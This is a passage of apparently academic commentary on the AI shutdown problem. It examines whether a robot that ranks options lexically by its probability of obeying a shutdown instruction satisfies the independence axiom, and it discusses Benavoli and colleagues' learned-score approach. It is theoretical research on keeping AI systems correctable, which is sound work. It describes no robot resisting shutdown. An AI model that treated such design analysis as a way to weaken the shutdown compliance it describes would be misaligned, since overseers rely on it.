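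The ranking satisfies independence if the robot compares options by the probability of obeying and uses the expected value of the task only to break ties. Both quantities are linear in the probabilities, so mixing two options with the same third lottery never changes their order. But the robot would abandon its whole task to raise its chance of obeying from 99.9999% to 99.99991%. Benavoli and colleagues see a similar problem with a strict rule against killing, which might stop a robot from driving at all. They think a shutdown instruction is clear enough to avoid the problem. Even with a clear instruction, though, a robot can rarely be certain that the signal will reach it or that its hardware will respond, so a practical version would have to ignore very small differences in probability.

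Benavoli and colleagues say they also relax independence, but in a limited sense. Their robot learns a single score for each option instead of estimating the person's probabilities and utilities separately, and whether those scores satisfy the axiom depends on the data. If the person avoids ambiguous bets, as most of Ellsberg's subjects did, the robot can learn to value options for that person by their worst case. It would still average over its own uncertainty about the person's scores in the ordinary way. Their solution to the shutdown problem does not require violating independence.
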